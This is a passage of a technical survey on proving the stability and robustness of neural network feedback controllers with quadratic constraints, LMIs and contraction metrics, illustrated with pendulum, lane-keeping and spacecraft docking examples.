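The first theorem requires an exactly linear plant, but real actuators are never exact. In the example above, the loop is stable with c = 1.4. If the actuator delivers 10 percent more than the policy outputs, the effective value of c is 1.54 and the equilibrium is unstable.

An actuator can also have memory, so that its error depends on past commands. Suppose the next state is 0.5x − z − q, where the error q is the output of an unknown component with input z and gain at most 0.1. A large error may follow a small command, so 0.01z² − q² can be negative at some steps, but its sum from step 0 to any later step N cannot be negative. This condition on the sum is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC) in discrete time, with a sum in place of the integral.

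The proof hardly changes. We look for λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0 such that

(change in V) + 2λz(cx − z) + μ(0.01z² − q²) < 0

for all x, z and q that are not all zero. For c = 1.3, λ = 0.85 and μ = 11 satisfy this condition. Summing it over time shows that V never exceeds its starting value, although it may rise at single steps, and that the state converges to zero. A policy with c = 1.3 is therefore safe from any such actuator error.

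The signals in an IQC may first pass through a filter, which helps when the size of an error depends on frequency, as it does with a time delay. If we treat a delayed signal as the original plus an error, the error for a sine wave of frequency ω and a delay θ has relative size 2|sin(ωθ/2)|. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, this is 10 percent at 1 radian per second but 200 percent at 31 radians per second. A plain gain bound would have to allow 200 percent at every frequency. A filter that amplifies high frequencies more than low ones lets the constraint be tighter at low frequencies, where the error is small. The Lund slides list an IQC of this kind for delays.

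Megretski and Rantzer set out the general framework in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997). The user assembles a proof from a library of known constraints on each uncertain or nonlinear component, and convex optimisation finds the multipliers. One example in the Lund slides is a servo motor with friction. The circle criterion can prove that the loop is stable when it has no delay. IQC software then analyses the same loop with an uncertain delay, solving for 62 unknowns.

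Their stability theorem uses constraints over all frequencies, which correspond to sums over infinite time. Such IQCs are called soft, while a hard IQC holds for the sum up to every finite step N. For example, the one-step delay q(k) = p(k−1) satisfies the constraint that the sum of q² − p² is non-negative as a soft IQC but not as a hard one. Over infinite time, the output has the same energy as the input, so the sum is zero. Up to step N, the sum is −p(N)², because the last input has not yet come out.

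The difference between hard and soft IQCs is essential for a region of attraction because the local sectors are valid only while the state remains in the ellipsoid. The proof must therefore bound V at every step, not only in the limit. Yin and colleagues use hard IQCs for this reason, but they note that other work has found ways to include soft ones. Seiler showed in 2015 that, under conditions on the signs of the constraint's blocks, one can rewrite a frequency-domain IQC as a hard one with a positive definite P.

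The second theorem of Yin and colleagues adds these constraints to the first theorem. The Lyapunov function now depends on both the plant's state and the filters' states. The filters start at zero, so the certified set is the slice of the larger ellipsoid where the filter states are zero. The theorem covers saturation, delay, unmodelled dynamics and slope-restricted nonlinearities, although neither of the paper's two examples includes a delay.

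### What a neuron's history adds

The same method can describe the neurons more precisely. A sector bound doesn't constrain how a neuron's outputs at different inputs relate to each other. A neuron that outputs 1 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of 2 satisfies the sector [0, 1] at both points, even though its output falls as its input rises. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 everywhere, and this slope restriction rules out such pairs.

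The off-by-one IQC, which Yin and colleagues take from work by Lessard, Recht and Packard on optimisation algorithms, uses the slope restriction by comparing consecutive steps. For slopes between 0 and 1, let y(k) = v(k) − z(k) be the part of the input that the neuron does not pass on. The constraint is

Σ z(k)(y(k) − y(k−1)) ≥ 0

for the sum up to every step, with y(−1) = 0. To see why it holds for tanh, note that z and y both increase with v, so z is an increasing function of y. The area F(y) under that function, measured from zero, is never negative. Since the function is increasing, each term of the sum is at least F(y(k)) − F(y(k−1)). Adding up these differences leaves F at the last step, which is at least zero.

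Suppose the input is 2 and then 1. For tanh, the two terms are about 1.00 and −0.61, so their sum is positive even though the second term is negative. For the impossible neuron from two paragraphs back, the terms are 0 and −2, so their sum is negative, which violates the constraint.

The off-by-one IQC is a simple member of a family that Zames and Falb introduced in 1968. Other members relate signals across longer stretches of time. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) describes the family as the most general known class of time-invariant multipliers for increasing functions that do not change over time.

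### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues applied their second theorem to the pendulum from the first section and to a model of a car keeping its lane. The car's network is the same size as the pendulum's.

The pendulum is nonlinear because gravity acts through the sine of the angle θ. The analysis replaces sin(θ) with θ − q, where q = θ − sin(θ) is small near the upright position. For angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, q lies between 0 and 0.087 times θ, which is a local sector, and its slope is at most 0.255. The motor's torque limit is another nonlinearity. If the network can command at most ū within the assumed interval, the saturated torque lies between 0.7/ū times the command and the command itself, which is also a local sector. With δ = 0.1, the LMIs had a solution, which gives an ellipse of angles and velocities from which the rod provably returns to upright.

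By construction, the ellipse contains no tilt beyond 42 degrees. The motor can hold the rod against gravity up to about 72 degrees, so the proof may well leave out states from which the controller would succeed. A wider limit on the angle would admit more states, but it would also require a looser sector for the sine.

The car travels at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour. Its state is the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The network sets the steering angle, which is limited to 30 degrees. Yin and colleagues trained it on roads with random curvature but certified it only for a straight road. They added an unknown linear component with gain at most 0.1 to the steering, much like the actuator error in the one-state example.

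They ran the analysis with the sector bounds alone and then with the off-by-one IQC as well:

| | Sector bounds only | With off-by-one IQC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| det(P⁻¹), at δ = 0.6 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Trace of P, at δ = 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Largest δ with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

Here P is the block for the car's own state. The determinant det(P⁻¹) rose by a factor of 3.4. Yin and colleagues call it proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, but the volume is proportional to its square root, so the certified volume grew by a factor of about 1.9. The last row is perhaps more informative. With the slope information, the proof allows first-layer inputs more than twice as large.

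The off-by-one IQC increases computing time because it requires storing one number per neuron. This adds 64 rows and columns to a matrix that would otherwise be little larger than the plant's four states require.

### Plants with uncertain coefficients

IQCs naturally describe a component with bounded gain. Engineers often have a simpler description, such as a range for each coefficient of the plant when they know a mass or stiffness only to within a few percent. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, extend the first theorem of Yin and colleagues to this case.

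The original decrease condition contains products of the plant's coefficients, which can make it awkward to handle between the ends of a range even when it holds at both ends. Zhang and Xu rewrite it as a larger LMI in which the coefficients appear only linearly. If this LMI holds at every corner of the box of possible coefficients, with the same P and the same multipliers, it holds throughout the box. But the number of corners doubles with each uncertain coefficient. A plant with two states and one input has six coefficients and 64 corners, while one with four states and one input has twenty coefficients and over a million corners. Checking the condition over the whole box is NP-hard in general, so Zhang and Xu also offer three smaller LMIs that are sufficient, and they prove that if one of the three has a solution, so do the others.

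The network can also be part of the plant model. In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, Shah and Cortés (2025) use a learned model in which neural networks describe how the control input affects the state. They write each nonlinear function f(x) as Δ(x)x, where Δ(x) is a matrix, and treat the matrix as uncertain within limits set by quadratic constraints. They then solve an LMI to find a controller that makes the equilibrium locally exponentially stable. The method covers every matrix within the limits, including many that the learned model never produces. Shah and Cortés accept this conservatism because the resulting problem is convex.

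Communication between sensor and controller also adds uncertainty. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) uses IQCs to estimate regions of attraction for loops where measurements arrive at irregular intervals.

### Stability margins

Engineers who certify conventional controllers, especially for aircraft, usually ask for stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the feedback can change before the loop becomes unstable. It is 1.5 in the one-state loop with c = 1, but only 1.07 with c = 1.4. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can tolerate. A loop with large margins of both kinds can still become unstable when gain and phase change slightly at the same time.

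The disk margin covers simultaneous changes. Between controller and plant, imagine a factor

(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2)

where δ is any complex number smaller in magnitude than some limit. A real δ changes the gain, an imaginary one changes the phase, and other values change both. With a limit of 0.353, the gain can vary between 0.70 and 1.43 times its nominal value, or about 3 decibels in either direction, and the phase by 20 degrees.

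This definition relies on frequency responses, which a neural network does not have. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) replaces the number δ with an unknown component, possibly nonlinear and time-varying, whose gain is below the same limit. That component satisfies an IQC like the one for the actuator error. Combining this IQC with the neurons' sector bounds gives an LMI, and checking the LMI for different limits finds the largest margin that the method can certify.

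The method was tested on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, using a controller with 16 neurons and two internal states. A correction during training kept the controller within the set that the LMI certifies at the limit of 0.353. Averaged over three runs, the certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. Unconstrained networks earned about 3,000, and a linear controller with the same guaranteed margin earned about 1,500.

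Junnarkar and colleagues proved the margin for a simple model with a rigid rod, but trained the controller in a simulation with a flexible one, to demonstrate designing with a simple model. The margin is meant to allow for such differences, but they do not prove that it covers the rod's bending. The simulation also limits the force to 20 newtons. If this limit is treated as a change of gain, it stays within the margin only for commands up to about 28 newtons, because above that the cart receives less than 0.70 times the commanded force.

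### Constraints only for what is unknown

In the pendulum and car examples, quadratic constraints are indispensable only for describing what is unknown, such as the error in the car's steering. They also stand in for functions that are known exactly, such as the sine, the torque limit and tanh.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, measured how much replacing known equations with quadratic constraints weakens the certificate. They kept the quadratic constraint for the unknown part and gave the exact equations for everything else to a verifier, a program that proves or refutes an inequality over a whole region. For example, to cover an unknown error w with |w| ≤ 0.25|u|, the verifier examines w = 0.25su for every s between −1 and 1.

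Their test case is a pendulum with the same mass and length as before and a slightly stronger motor, whose maximum torque of 0.75 newton metres is just enough to hold the rod at any angle. Using the same controller and quadratic function V for each method, they computed the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ ρ that the method could certify. The set's size is its area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

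| Claim | Area with LMI | Area with verifier | Time with LMI | Time with verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded effect of torque disturbances | 0.16 | 8.2 | 2 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Stability with actuator error up to 25 percent | 0.80 | 6.0 | 2 seconds | 21 minutes |

The controller, V and the claims are the same, so the differences in area, by factors of 51 and 7.6, come entirely from replacing known functions by sectors. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the LMI because Junnarkar and colleagues fixed V in advance. Letting the solver choose P, as Yin and colleagues did, might recover part of the lost area.

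*Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak, 2026) replaces quadratic inequalities with polynomial ones of higher degree. These can be more accurate because they can follow a curved function more closely than a pair of straight lines can. The paper also shows how to convert existing IQCs into this form.

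## What is gained by comparing pairs of trajectories?

The proofs in the previous section measure deviations from a known equilibrium. When the network has biases, the equilibrium is rarely known, because training the biases moves it, and a controller that must follow a changing reference has no fixed equilibrium. An incremental analysis avoids the problem by comparing two trajectories of the same loop.

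Suppose the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) should follow a reference r(k), and the policy is u = −tanh(x − r). Run the loop twice with the same reference but different starting states, and write Δ for the difference between the runs. The reference cancels when we subtract the neuron's two inputs, which leaves

Δx(k+1) = 0.5Δx(k) − Δz(k)

where Δz is the difference between the two values of tanh. Since the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, Δz lies between 0 and Δx, and the distance between the runs at least halves at every step. This holds for every reference signal, including those that never occurred in training. A trained bias enters the formula in the same place as r, so it cancels too.

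The calculation proves that the effect of the starting state dies out, but not that the controller tracks the reference well. With the reference r held at 1, both runs settle at about 0.66.

### Constraints on differences

A function φ is slope-restricted to [α, β] if

α ≤ (φ(v) − φ(v′))/(v − v′) ≤ β

for every two different inputs v and v′. With Δv = v − v′ and Δz = φ(v) − φ(v′), we can write this as

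(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality on the differences between any two input-output pairs of a component. If φ(0) = 0, setting v′ to zero gives the sector bound of the previous section.

For a component with several inputs and outputs, Shah and Cortés write the constraint as yᵀQy ≥ 0, where Q is a symmetric matrix and y stacks Δz and Δv. If Q has diagonal blocks −I and L²I and zeros elsewhere, the constraint becomes L²‖Δv‖² − ‖Δz‖² ≥ 0. A Lipschitz bound is therefore the special case that omits the product of Δv and Δz, and this product is the term that depends on the sign of the feedback.

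Components with memory need a sum over time. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, define an incremental integral quadratic constraint (incremental IQC) by

Σ σ(Δu(k), Δy(k)) ≥ −κ

for the sum up to every step. Here u is the component's input, y is its output and σ is a quadratic function. The number κ ≥ 0 depends on the two starting states and is zero when they coincide. Choosing σ = γ²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖² gives

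Σ‖Δy(k)‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖Δu(k)‖² + κ

and the component then has an incremental gain of at most γ. This is a Lipschitz bound for whole signals.

A small ordinary gain does not imply a small incremental gain. The function u·sin(u²) never exceeds |u| in magnitude, so its gain is at most 1. But near u = 10 its slope reaches about 200, so a change of 0.01 in the input can change the output by about 2. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) points to a similar feedback loop, in which the gain is guaranteed to be finite but small changes in the input lead to significant changes in the output.

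The matching notion of stability is contraction. A system is contracting if any two trajectories x and x′ with the same inputs satisfy

‖x(k) − x′(k)‖ ≤ Kαᵏ‖x(0) − x′(0)‖

for some K > 0 and some α with 0 ≤ α < 1. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call K the overshoot, because a value above 1 allows two trajectories to move apart before they approach each other. This happens in the linear loop x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + x₂(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k) from the first section. Two runs that start (0, 1) apart are at distances of 1.12, 1.03 and 0.76 after one, two and three steps.

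Barbara and colleagues argue that stability about one known equilibrium is not enough for reinforcement learning, because its users want controllers that perform well over a wide range of operating conditions, some of which may not appear in the training data. Contraction covers all of these conditions at once, to the extent that the model covers them.

### A loop that converges but fails the simplest test

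The loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)) illustrates the drawback of this generality. Every trajectory that starts with |x| below about 5.0 converges to zero, as the previous section proved with V(x) = x². Yet the distance between runs that start at 3 and 3.1 grows from 0.100 to 0.119 in one step and reaches 0.173 after four, before it shrinks to zero.

The slope of the map is 0.2 + tanh²(x), which is below 1 only for |x| below about 1.44, so the map brings neighbouring states closer together only in that range. The sector proof needed the line from the origin to the graph of tanh to be steep enough, and it still is at x = 4, where its slope is 0.25. But the tangent to the graph there has a slope of only 0.0013, so the neuron's output is nearly the same for two states near 4, and the difference between them grows by a factor of almost 1.2.

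The range up to 1.44 matters in practice when a constant push r > 0 is added to the next state. For r below about 0.606, the loop has a stable equilibrium between 0 and 1.44. For any larger r, the stable equilibrium disappears and a state that starts at zero grows without limit. The proof with V(x) = x² doesn't rule this out, because it covers only r = 0.

### Measuring distance differently

Without the push, the loop does contract on the whole range |x| ≤ 4, but we need a different measure of distance to prove it. Let h(x) = x/(5 − |x|), and take |h(x) − h(x′)| as the distance between two states. This stretches the scale near the boundary at 5. The starting states 3 and 3.1 are 0.132 apart on the new scale, and 0.109 apart after one step. The new distance between any two states in the range |x| ≤ 4 shrinks by at least 16 percent per step. The slope of h varies between 0.2 and 5 on this range,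 so in ordinary distance the loop satisfies the definition of contraction with α = 0.84 and K = 25.

A distance that shrinks in this way is called a contraction metric. With several states, the usual form is a positive definite matrix M(x) that varies with the state and sets the length of a small displacement δ as the square root of δᵀM(x)δ. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, represent M by a neural network and require

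(g(x) − g(y))ᵀM(g(x))(g(x) − g(y)) ≤ ρ²(x − y)ᵀM(x)(x − y)

for some ρ < 1 and all x and y in a forward invariant set that lie within a small distance of each other. Pairs that are far apart then follow automatically. Join two states by a curve inside the set and apply g to all of it. Each short piece shrinks by the factor ρ or more, and so does the whole curve. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest such curve (strictly, the limit of ever shorter ones), so it shrinks as well.

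Earlier conditions used the derivative of g, which does not exist everywhere when the network contains ReLU neurons. The new condition requires only that g be continuous, but the verifier must search over the state and the displacement together, which doubles the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues report the first formally verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum under a network controller with full state feedback.

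Verifying such metrics is still an active problem. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, considers loops where both the controller and the metric are networks, again using a pendulum as the example. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) says that earlier verification methods depend on Lipschitz-based sampling or over-conservative bounds, and proposes tighter bounds. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) points out that a trained metric can fail in two ways. It may violate the inequality at states between the samples, or a verifier with a conservative margin may reject it even though it satisfies the inequality everywhere.

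### Multipliers that fail for pairs

The change to differences also removes some of the sharper tools of the previous section. The off-by-one IQC, which almost doubled the certified volume for the car, compares a neuron's behaviour at consecutive steps. For differences it would read

Σ Δz(k)(Δy(k) − Δy(k−1)) ≥ 0

with Δy = Δv − Δz, and tanh violates it. Let the neuron's input be 3 and then 0 in one run, and 4 and then 0.5 in the other. At the first step tanh is almost flat and passes on 0.4 percent of the input difference, while at the second it passes on 92 percent. The two terms of the sum are about 0.004 and −0.443. Each run on its own satisfies the original constraint, but the difference between them behaves like the output of a neuron whose slope changes over time.

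For the same reason, the wider family of Zames-Falb multipliers generally does not carry over to differences between trajectories. Revay and colleagues note a similar problem for multipliers that rely on all neurons sharing one activation function. The circle criterion does carry over, because it uses only constraints that hold at each step separately.

Whether a loop needs a finite incremental gain depends on the task. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* argues that a loop can be insensitive to noise without one. It defines a weaker property, finite-gain offset stability, under which noise of small power produces an output of small power when all other inputs are constant. This may well be enough for a controller that holds one setpoint at a time, but it does not cover a reference that keeps changing.

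### A test with every neuron in it

The docking example in the section on Lipschitz bounds comes from an incremental analysis by Wang and colleagues. Their loop consists of a linear plant, a network with biases and an uncertain component that satisfies known incremental IQCs. A disturbance d enters the loop, and e is the output of interest, such as the spacecraft's position and velocity. The test looks for a positive definite matrix P and non-negative multipliers such that

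(change in V) + ‖Δe‖² − γ²‖Δd‖² + 2Σλᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) + (terms for the uncertain component) < 0

for all differences that are not all zero. Here V is the quadratic function with matrix P, applied to the difference between the two runs' states, including the states of any filters in the IQCs. As in the earlier proofs, the constraint terms never total less than zero, so summing the inequality over time gives

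Σ‖Δe(k)‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖Δd(k)‖² + V(0)

where V(0) is the value of V at the start. So γ bounds the incremental gain. Without a disturbance, the same inequality shows that the distance between any two runs goes to zero.

As in LipSDP, the condition is an LMI whose size grows with the number of neurons. For a plant with five states and a network of 60 layers with 50 neurons each, the matrix has 3,008 rows. With 5,000 such layers, it would have about 250,000.

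### Splitting the test where the network meets the plant

The plant and the network affect each other only through the network's input ξ and its output w. It is therefore possible to put a quadratic function

s = ΔξᵀY₁Δξ + 2ΔξᵀY₃Δw + ΔwᵀY₂Δw

between them and to split the LMI in two. One half contains the plant's terms minus s, the other contains the neurons' terms plus s, and both must be negative. Adding them gives back the full LMI. Wang and colleagues prove that the split itself loses nothing, because whenever the full LMI has a solution, suitable matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ exist.

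The small-gain test is the special case Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound. The condition on the neurons is then LipSDP, and the condition on the plant is the small-gain LMI. Setting Y₃ to zero removes the product of input and output, which is why the small-gain test certified only a third of the stabilising range in the earlier one-state loop.

An earlier method also summarised a network by its input and output differences. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) finds such a constraint over a region and uses it both for local Lipschitz bounds and for closed-loop stability. Wang and colleagues aim at much deeper networks, for which the neurons' half of the split LMI is itself too large. They proceed in rounds:

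1. Choose Y₁ and run a fast Lipschitz estimator, such as ECLipsE, to set the multipliers of every layer except the last.
2. Eliminate those layers one at a time, which leaves a matrix whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers and on the rest of the loop.
3. Solve for P, Y₂, Y₃, the multipliers of the last layer and those of the uncertain component.
4. If no certificate results, hold Y₂, Y₃ and the neurons' multipliers fixed, improve Y₁ and P, and start again.

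For the 5,000-layer network, the largest LMI in step 3 has 108 rows, although the Lipschitz estimator still has to process every layer. The estimator sets the multipliers for the earlier layers before the solver takes the plant into account, so the method can't choose all the multipliers jointly. If the rounds end without a certificate, the program returns "unknown", but the full LMI may still have a solution.

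### How much the reduced test loses

Wang and colleagues compared the tests on networks of increasing depth with 50 neurons per layer. These are the upper bounds they obtained on the incremental gain for the five-state plant, where lower is better. ECLipsE-GC refines ECLipsE-Fast.

| Test | Lipschitz estimator | 20 layers | 60 layers | 80 layers | 5,000 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
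| Full | none | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced | EP-LipSDP | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.73 | out of memory |
| Reduced | ECLipsE | 8.25 | 7.90 | 7.94 | over an hour |
| Reduced | ECLipsE-GC | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.50 | 7.72 |
| Small-gain | EP-LipSDP | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.35 | out of memory |
| Small-gain | ECLipsE-GC | 10.74 | 10.73 | 10.73 | 10.29 |

Some entries have no number because of the laptop's limits, not because the loop is unstable or the LMI has no solution. Each column is for a different network, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

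Where the full test finished, the reduced test with EP-LipSDP gave a bound within 3 percent of the full test's. At 5,000 layers there is no full result to compare with, but the reduced test's bound was still 25 percent below the best small-gain bound. The tests ranked the same way for a plant with one state at 20 layers, with bounds of 6.48 for the full test, 6.51 for the best reduced test and 7.40 for the best small-gain test. The published running times cover a single check at the final value of γ, not the search for that value.

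For the docking spacecraft, the network has 514 neurons, including the two at its output, and all three tests ran:

| Test | Rows in the largest control LMI | Best bound on the incremental gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 522 | 1.15 |
| Reduced | 266 | 1.23 |
| Small-gain | 10 | 1.79 |

The bound of 1.15 has a concrete meaning. Take two runs from the same starting state, and let their thrust disturbances differ by 1 newton during a single one-second step. The differences between the two runs' states, squared and summed over all later steps, then total at most 1.15², or about 1.3. (The sum mixes metres with metres per second, so the number depends on the choice of units.)

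The reduced test recovers seven eighths of what the small-gain test loses. Even with the loosest estimator, its bound of 1.48 is better than the best small-gain bound. The full test is feasible at the size of the docking study, so the study supports the accuracy of the reduced test but not the need for it. The evidence for that need comes from the artificial deep networks.

### Runs that approach each other without settling

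If the distance between any two runs goes to zero, it is tempting to conclude that they all come to rest at some point. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + b + β(k)x(k)

The constant b is the output of a one-neuron network whose input weight is zero, and β(k) is an uncertain gain that alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. The distance between two runs shrinks to 70 percent of its previous value at one step and to 60 percent at the next, and the LMI has a solution with P = 0.245. But the state can't converge to a point x* unless b is zero, because x* would have to satisfy both 0.3x* = b and 0.4x* = b. With b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

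This cannot happen if at least one trajectory converges to a point, because every other trajectory approaches that trajectory and so converges to the same point. This condition holds when all the biases are zero, because a loop that starts at zero then stays there. It also holds when the loop has no uncertain component. The closed loop is then a fixed map that shrinks the distance defined by P by at least a constant factor, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The problem can therefore arise only when the loop has both nonzero biases and an uncertain component.

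Even then, the state cannot escape to infinity if the uncertain component satisfies a somewhat stronger condition. Its incremental IQC must still hold when each step k is weighted by ρ⁻ᵏ for some ρ below 1, so that later steps count more. Constraints that hold at every step, such as the 5 percent limit on the spacecraft's thrust errors, satisfy this automatically.

The spacecraft's network has biases, so its certificate proves that the state stays bounded but not that the spacecraft comes to rest. If the thrust errors are constant, Banach's theorem applies again and the spacecraft does come to rest, although the biases may shift the resting point away from the dock.

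## Can a controller be trained so that it is certified at every step?

The tests described so far apply to networks that have already been trained. If the LMI has no solution, the engineer is left with a controller but no proof, and Jin and Lavaei's power grid example showed that training on reward alone can lead towards instability. Researchers have therefore made the certificate part of training. Some check it after training, some restore it after every update, and some choose the parameters so that no update can invalidate it.

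### Certifying after training

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study controllers of the form

z = φ(Wz + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vz + c

where y is the measurement and z holds the outputs of the neurons. Because z appears on both sides, a neuron's output can depend on every other neuron's output and on its own. Such a layer is called implicit. A feedforward network is the special case in which each neuron depends only on earlier layers.

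An implicit equation may not define a controller, because it can have several solutions or none. For a single ReLU neuron, z = max(0, 2z − 1) has two solutions, 0 and 1, and z = max(0, z + 1) has none. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore require the absolute values in each row of W to sum to at most some κ < 1. Applying the right side of the equation then multiplies the distance between any two candidates for z by at most κ, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution.

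Their procedure, for a linear plant, has four steps:

1. Simulate the loop and update the parameters to lower a cost. After each update, move W to the nearest matrix that meets the row-sum limit.
2. Stop training and solve an LMI for this fixed controller, with sector bounds for the neurons.
3. If the LMI has a solution, accept the controller.
4. If not, add the size of the violation to the training cost, change the architecture or restart from a certified linear controller. Then return to step 1.

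The proof does not depend on how training found the controller, and the solver has to run only once per round. But controllers may be unstable during training, and nothing guarantees that any round will end with a certificate. Calafiore and El Ghaoui call the procedure a heuristic, and none of their three examples runs the training loop.

One example tests the LMI on the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). The controller's two neurons use the leaky ReLU, which here halves negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Because the slope never falls below 0.5, the sector excludes a neuron that always outputs zero, so the LMI can certify this unstable plant from every starting state. The certificate gives an upper bound of 1.30x(0)² on a discounted sum of squared states and inputs, whose true value is 1.07x(0)².

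Another example shows why a network can be preferable to a linear controller. The plant is x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) with |u| ≤ 1, and the starting state is uniform between −1 and 1. A linear controller must stay within the limit at both ends of this interval, so its first move can have a slope of at most 1 in magnitude. A network with two ReLU neurons can use a slope of −1.5 near zero and saturate further out. The sum of squared states averages 0.361 for this network and at least 0.417 for any linear controller, even one with memory. The proof is a direct calculation for one hand-built network, with no training or LMI.

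### Training against counterexamples

The study by Junnarkar and colleagues that compared an LMI with a verifier on a pendulum also trained the controller for the verifier:

1. Start with a controller and a quadratic V from an LMI, and choose a box of states.
2. In each round, draw random points from the box. Also search by gradient descent for points where the certificate's inequality fails.
3. Update the controller and V to reduce the violations at these points and to enlarge the set V(x) ≤ ρ.
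4. When the search has found no violation for several rounds in a row, simulate trajectories from a larger box. Extend the box to cover those that converge, and stop when it no longer grows.
5. Fix the controller and V, and use the verifier to find the largest ρ that it can certify.

Random points alone are not enough, because they can miss violations that occupy a thin region. If the verifier rejects a value of ρ, the program tries a smaller one instead of returning to training, so the resulting guarantee is smaller.

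The first row repeats the earlier verifier results as a baseline, and the times cover both training and verification:

| What training changes | Area, bounded effect of disturbances | Time | Area, actuator error up to 25 percent | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| V only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

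Training raised the areas by 52 and 35 percent. The largest certified area is 78 times what the LMI could certify, but most of that gain came from the verifier, before any training. In the disturbance test, the gradient search found no counterexample up to an area of 13.1, so the verifier's 12.5 is close to the most it could have certified for this V. The plant and controller together have only four states.

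### Projecting after every update

The rescaling of weights by Jin and Lavaei is a cheap form of projection, which moves the parameters back into a set that has a proof. Projecting onto the solutions of an LMI admits more controllers. Gu and colleagues did this for recurrent networks in 2021. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, extended the method to implicit networks with memory and to guarantees about disturbances. (A dissipative loop has a function V that grows by no more than a chosen supply of energy. A supply of zero gives stability, and other choices bound the effect of disturbances.)

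Training a controller under the certificate is difficult because the certificate's condition is linear in P only while the controller is fixed. Take the continuous-time plant dx/dt = x + u with u = kx and V = px². V decreases if p(1 + k) < 0, which is not linear in p and k together because it contains the product pk. With the new unknown n = pk, the conditions become p > 0 and p + n < 0, which are linear, and k = n/p recovers the controller. A longer change of variables does the same for an uncertain plant with a neural network.

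Each training round then runs as follows:

1. Let the reinforcement learning algorithm update the controller.
2. With the controller fixed, solve an LMI for P and the multipliers. If a solution exists, keep the controller.
3. If not, switch to the new variables and find the nearest point that satisfies the LMI there. This gives a new P and new multipliers.
4. Hold these fixed and find the nearest controller that they certify.

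The last step is useful because two controllers can be close in the new variables but far apart in their actual weights.

The method needs a plant model made of a linear part and an uncertain component with a known IQC, but it doesn't need a stabilising controller to start from. In the experiments, a projection starting from zero produced the initial linear controller.

The main drawback is the size of the semidefinite programs. The work for a projection grows as n⁶, where n is the number of plant states plus the number of neurons. For a plant with two states, going from 16 neurons to 64 multiplies this work by about 2,400. The work for the check in step 2 grows as the fourth power of the number of neurons, and the check often makes the projection unnecessary.

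Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a reward that penalised only torque. The unconstrained networks learned to output zero torque, which avoids the penalty but lets the pendulum fall. The projected network kept the pendulum stable and incurred about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee, although it took longer to bring the pendulum upright. The certificate assumes that the pendulum stays within 180 degrees of upright, and the model has no torque limit.

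They also varied the settings, with three runs for each. The cost is a fraction of its largest possible value:

| Setting | Mean cost |
| --- | --- |
| 8 neurons | 0.00 |
| 16 neurons | 0.05 |
| 32 neurons | 0.27 |
| Projection after every update | 0.02 |
| Projection after every 5th update | 0.05 |
| Projection after every 20th update | 0.23 |

Adding neurons made the result worse, which the authors attribute to unstable training. Projecting less often saves time but leaves the controllers between projections without a certificate.

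A variant that takes less computation drops the projection and penalises violations of the LMI during training. On the pendulum, it reached a similar control cost without solving any semidefinite programs. However, Junnarkar and colleagues had to try four penalty weights to find one whose final controller satisfied the LMI, and they report inconsistent performance across their examples.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

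Projection is unnecessary if every possible value of the parameters gives a certified network. In 2023, Wang and Manchester published such a construction for Lipschitz bounds. One layer maps its input h to

y = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b)

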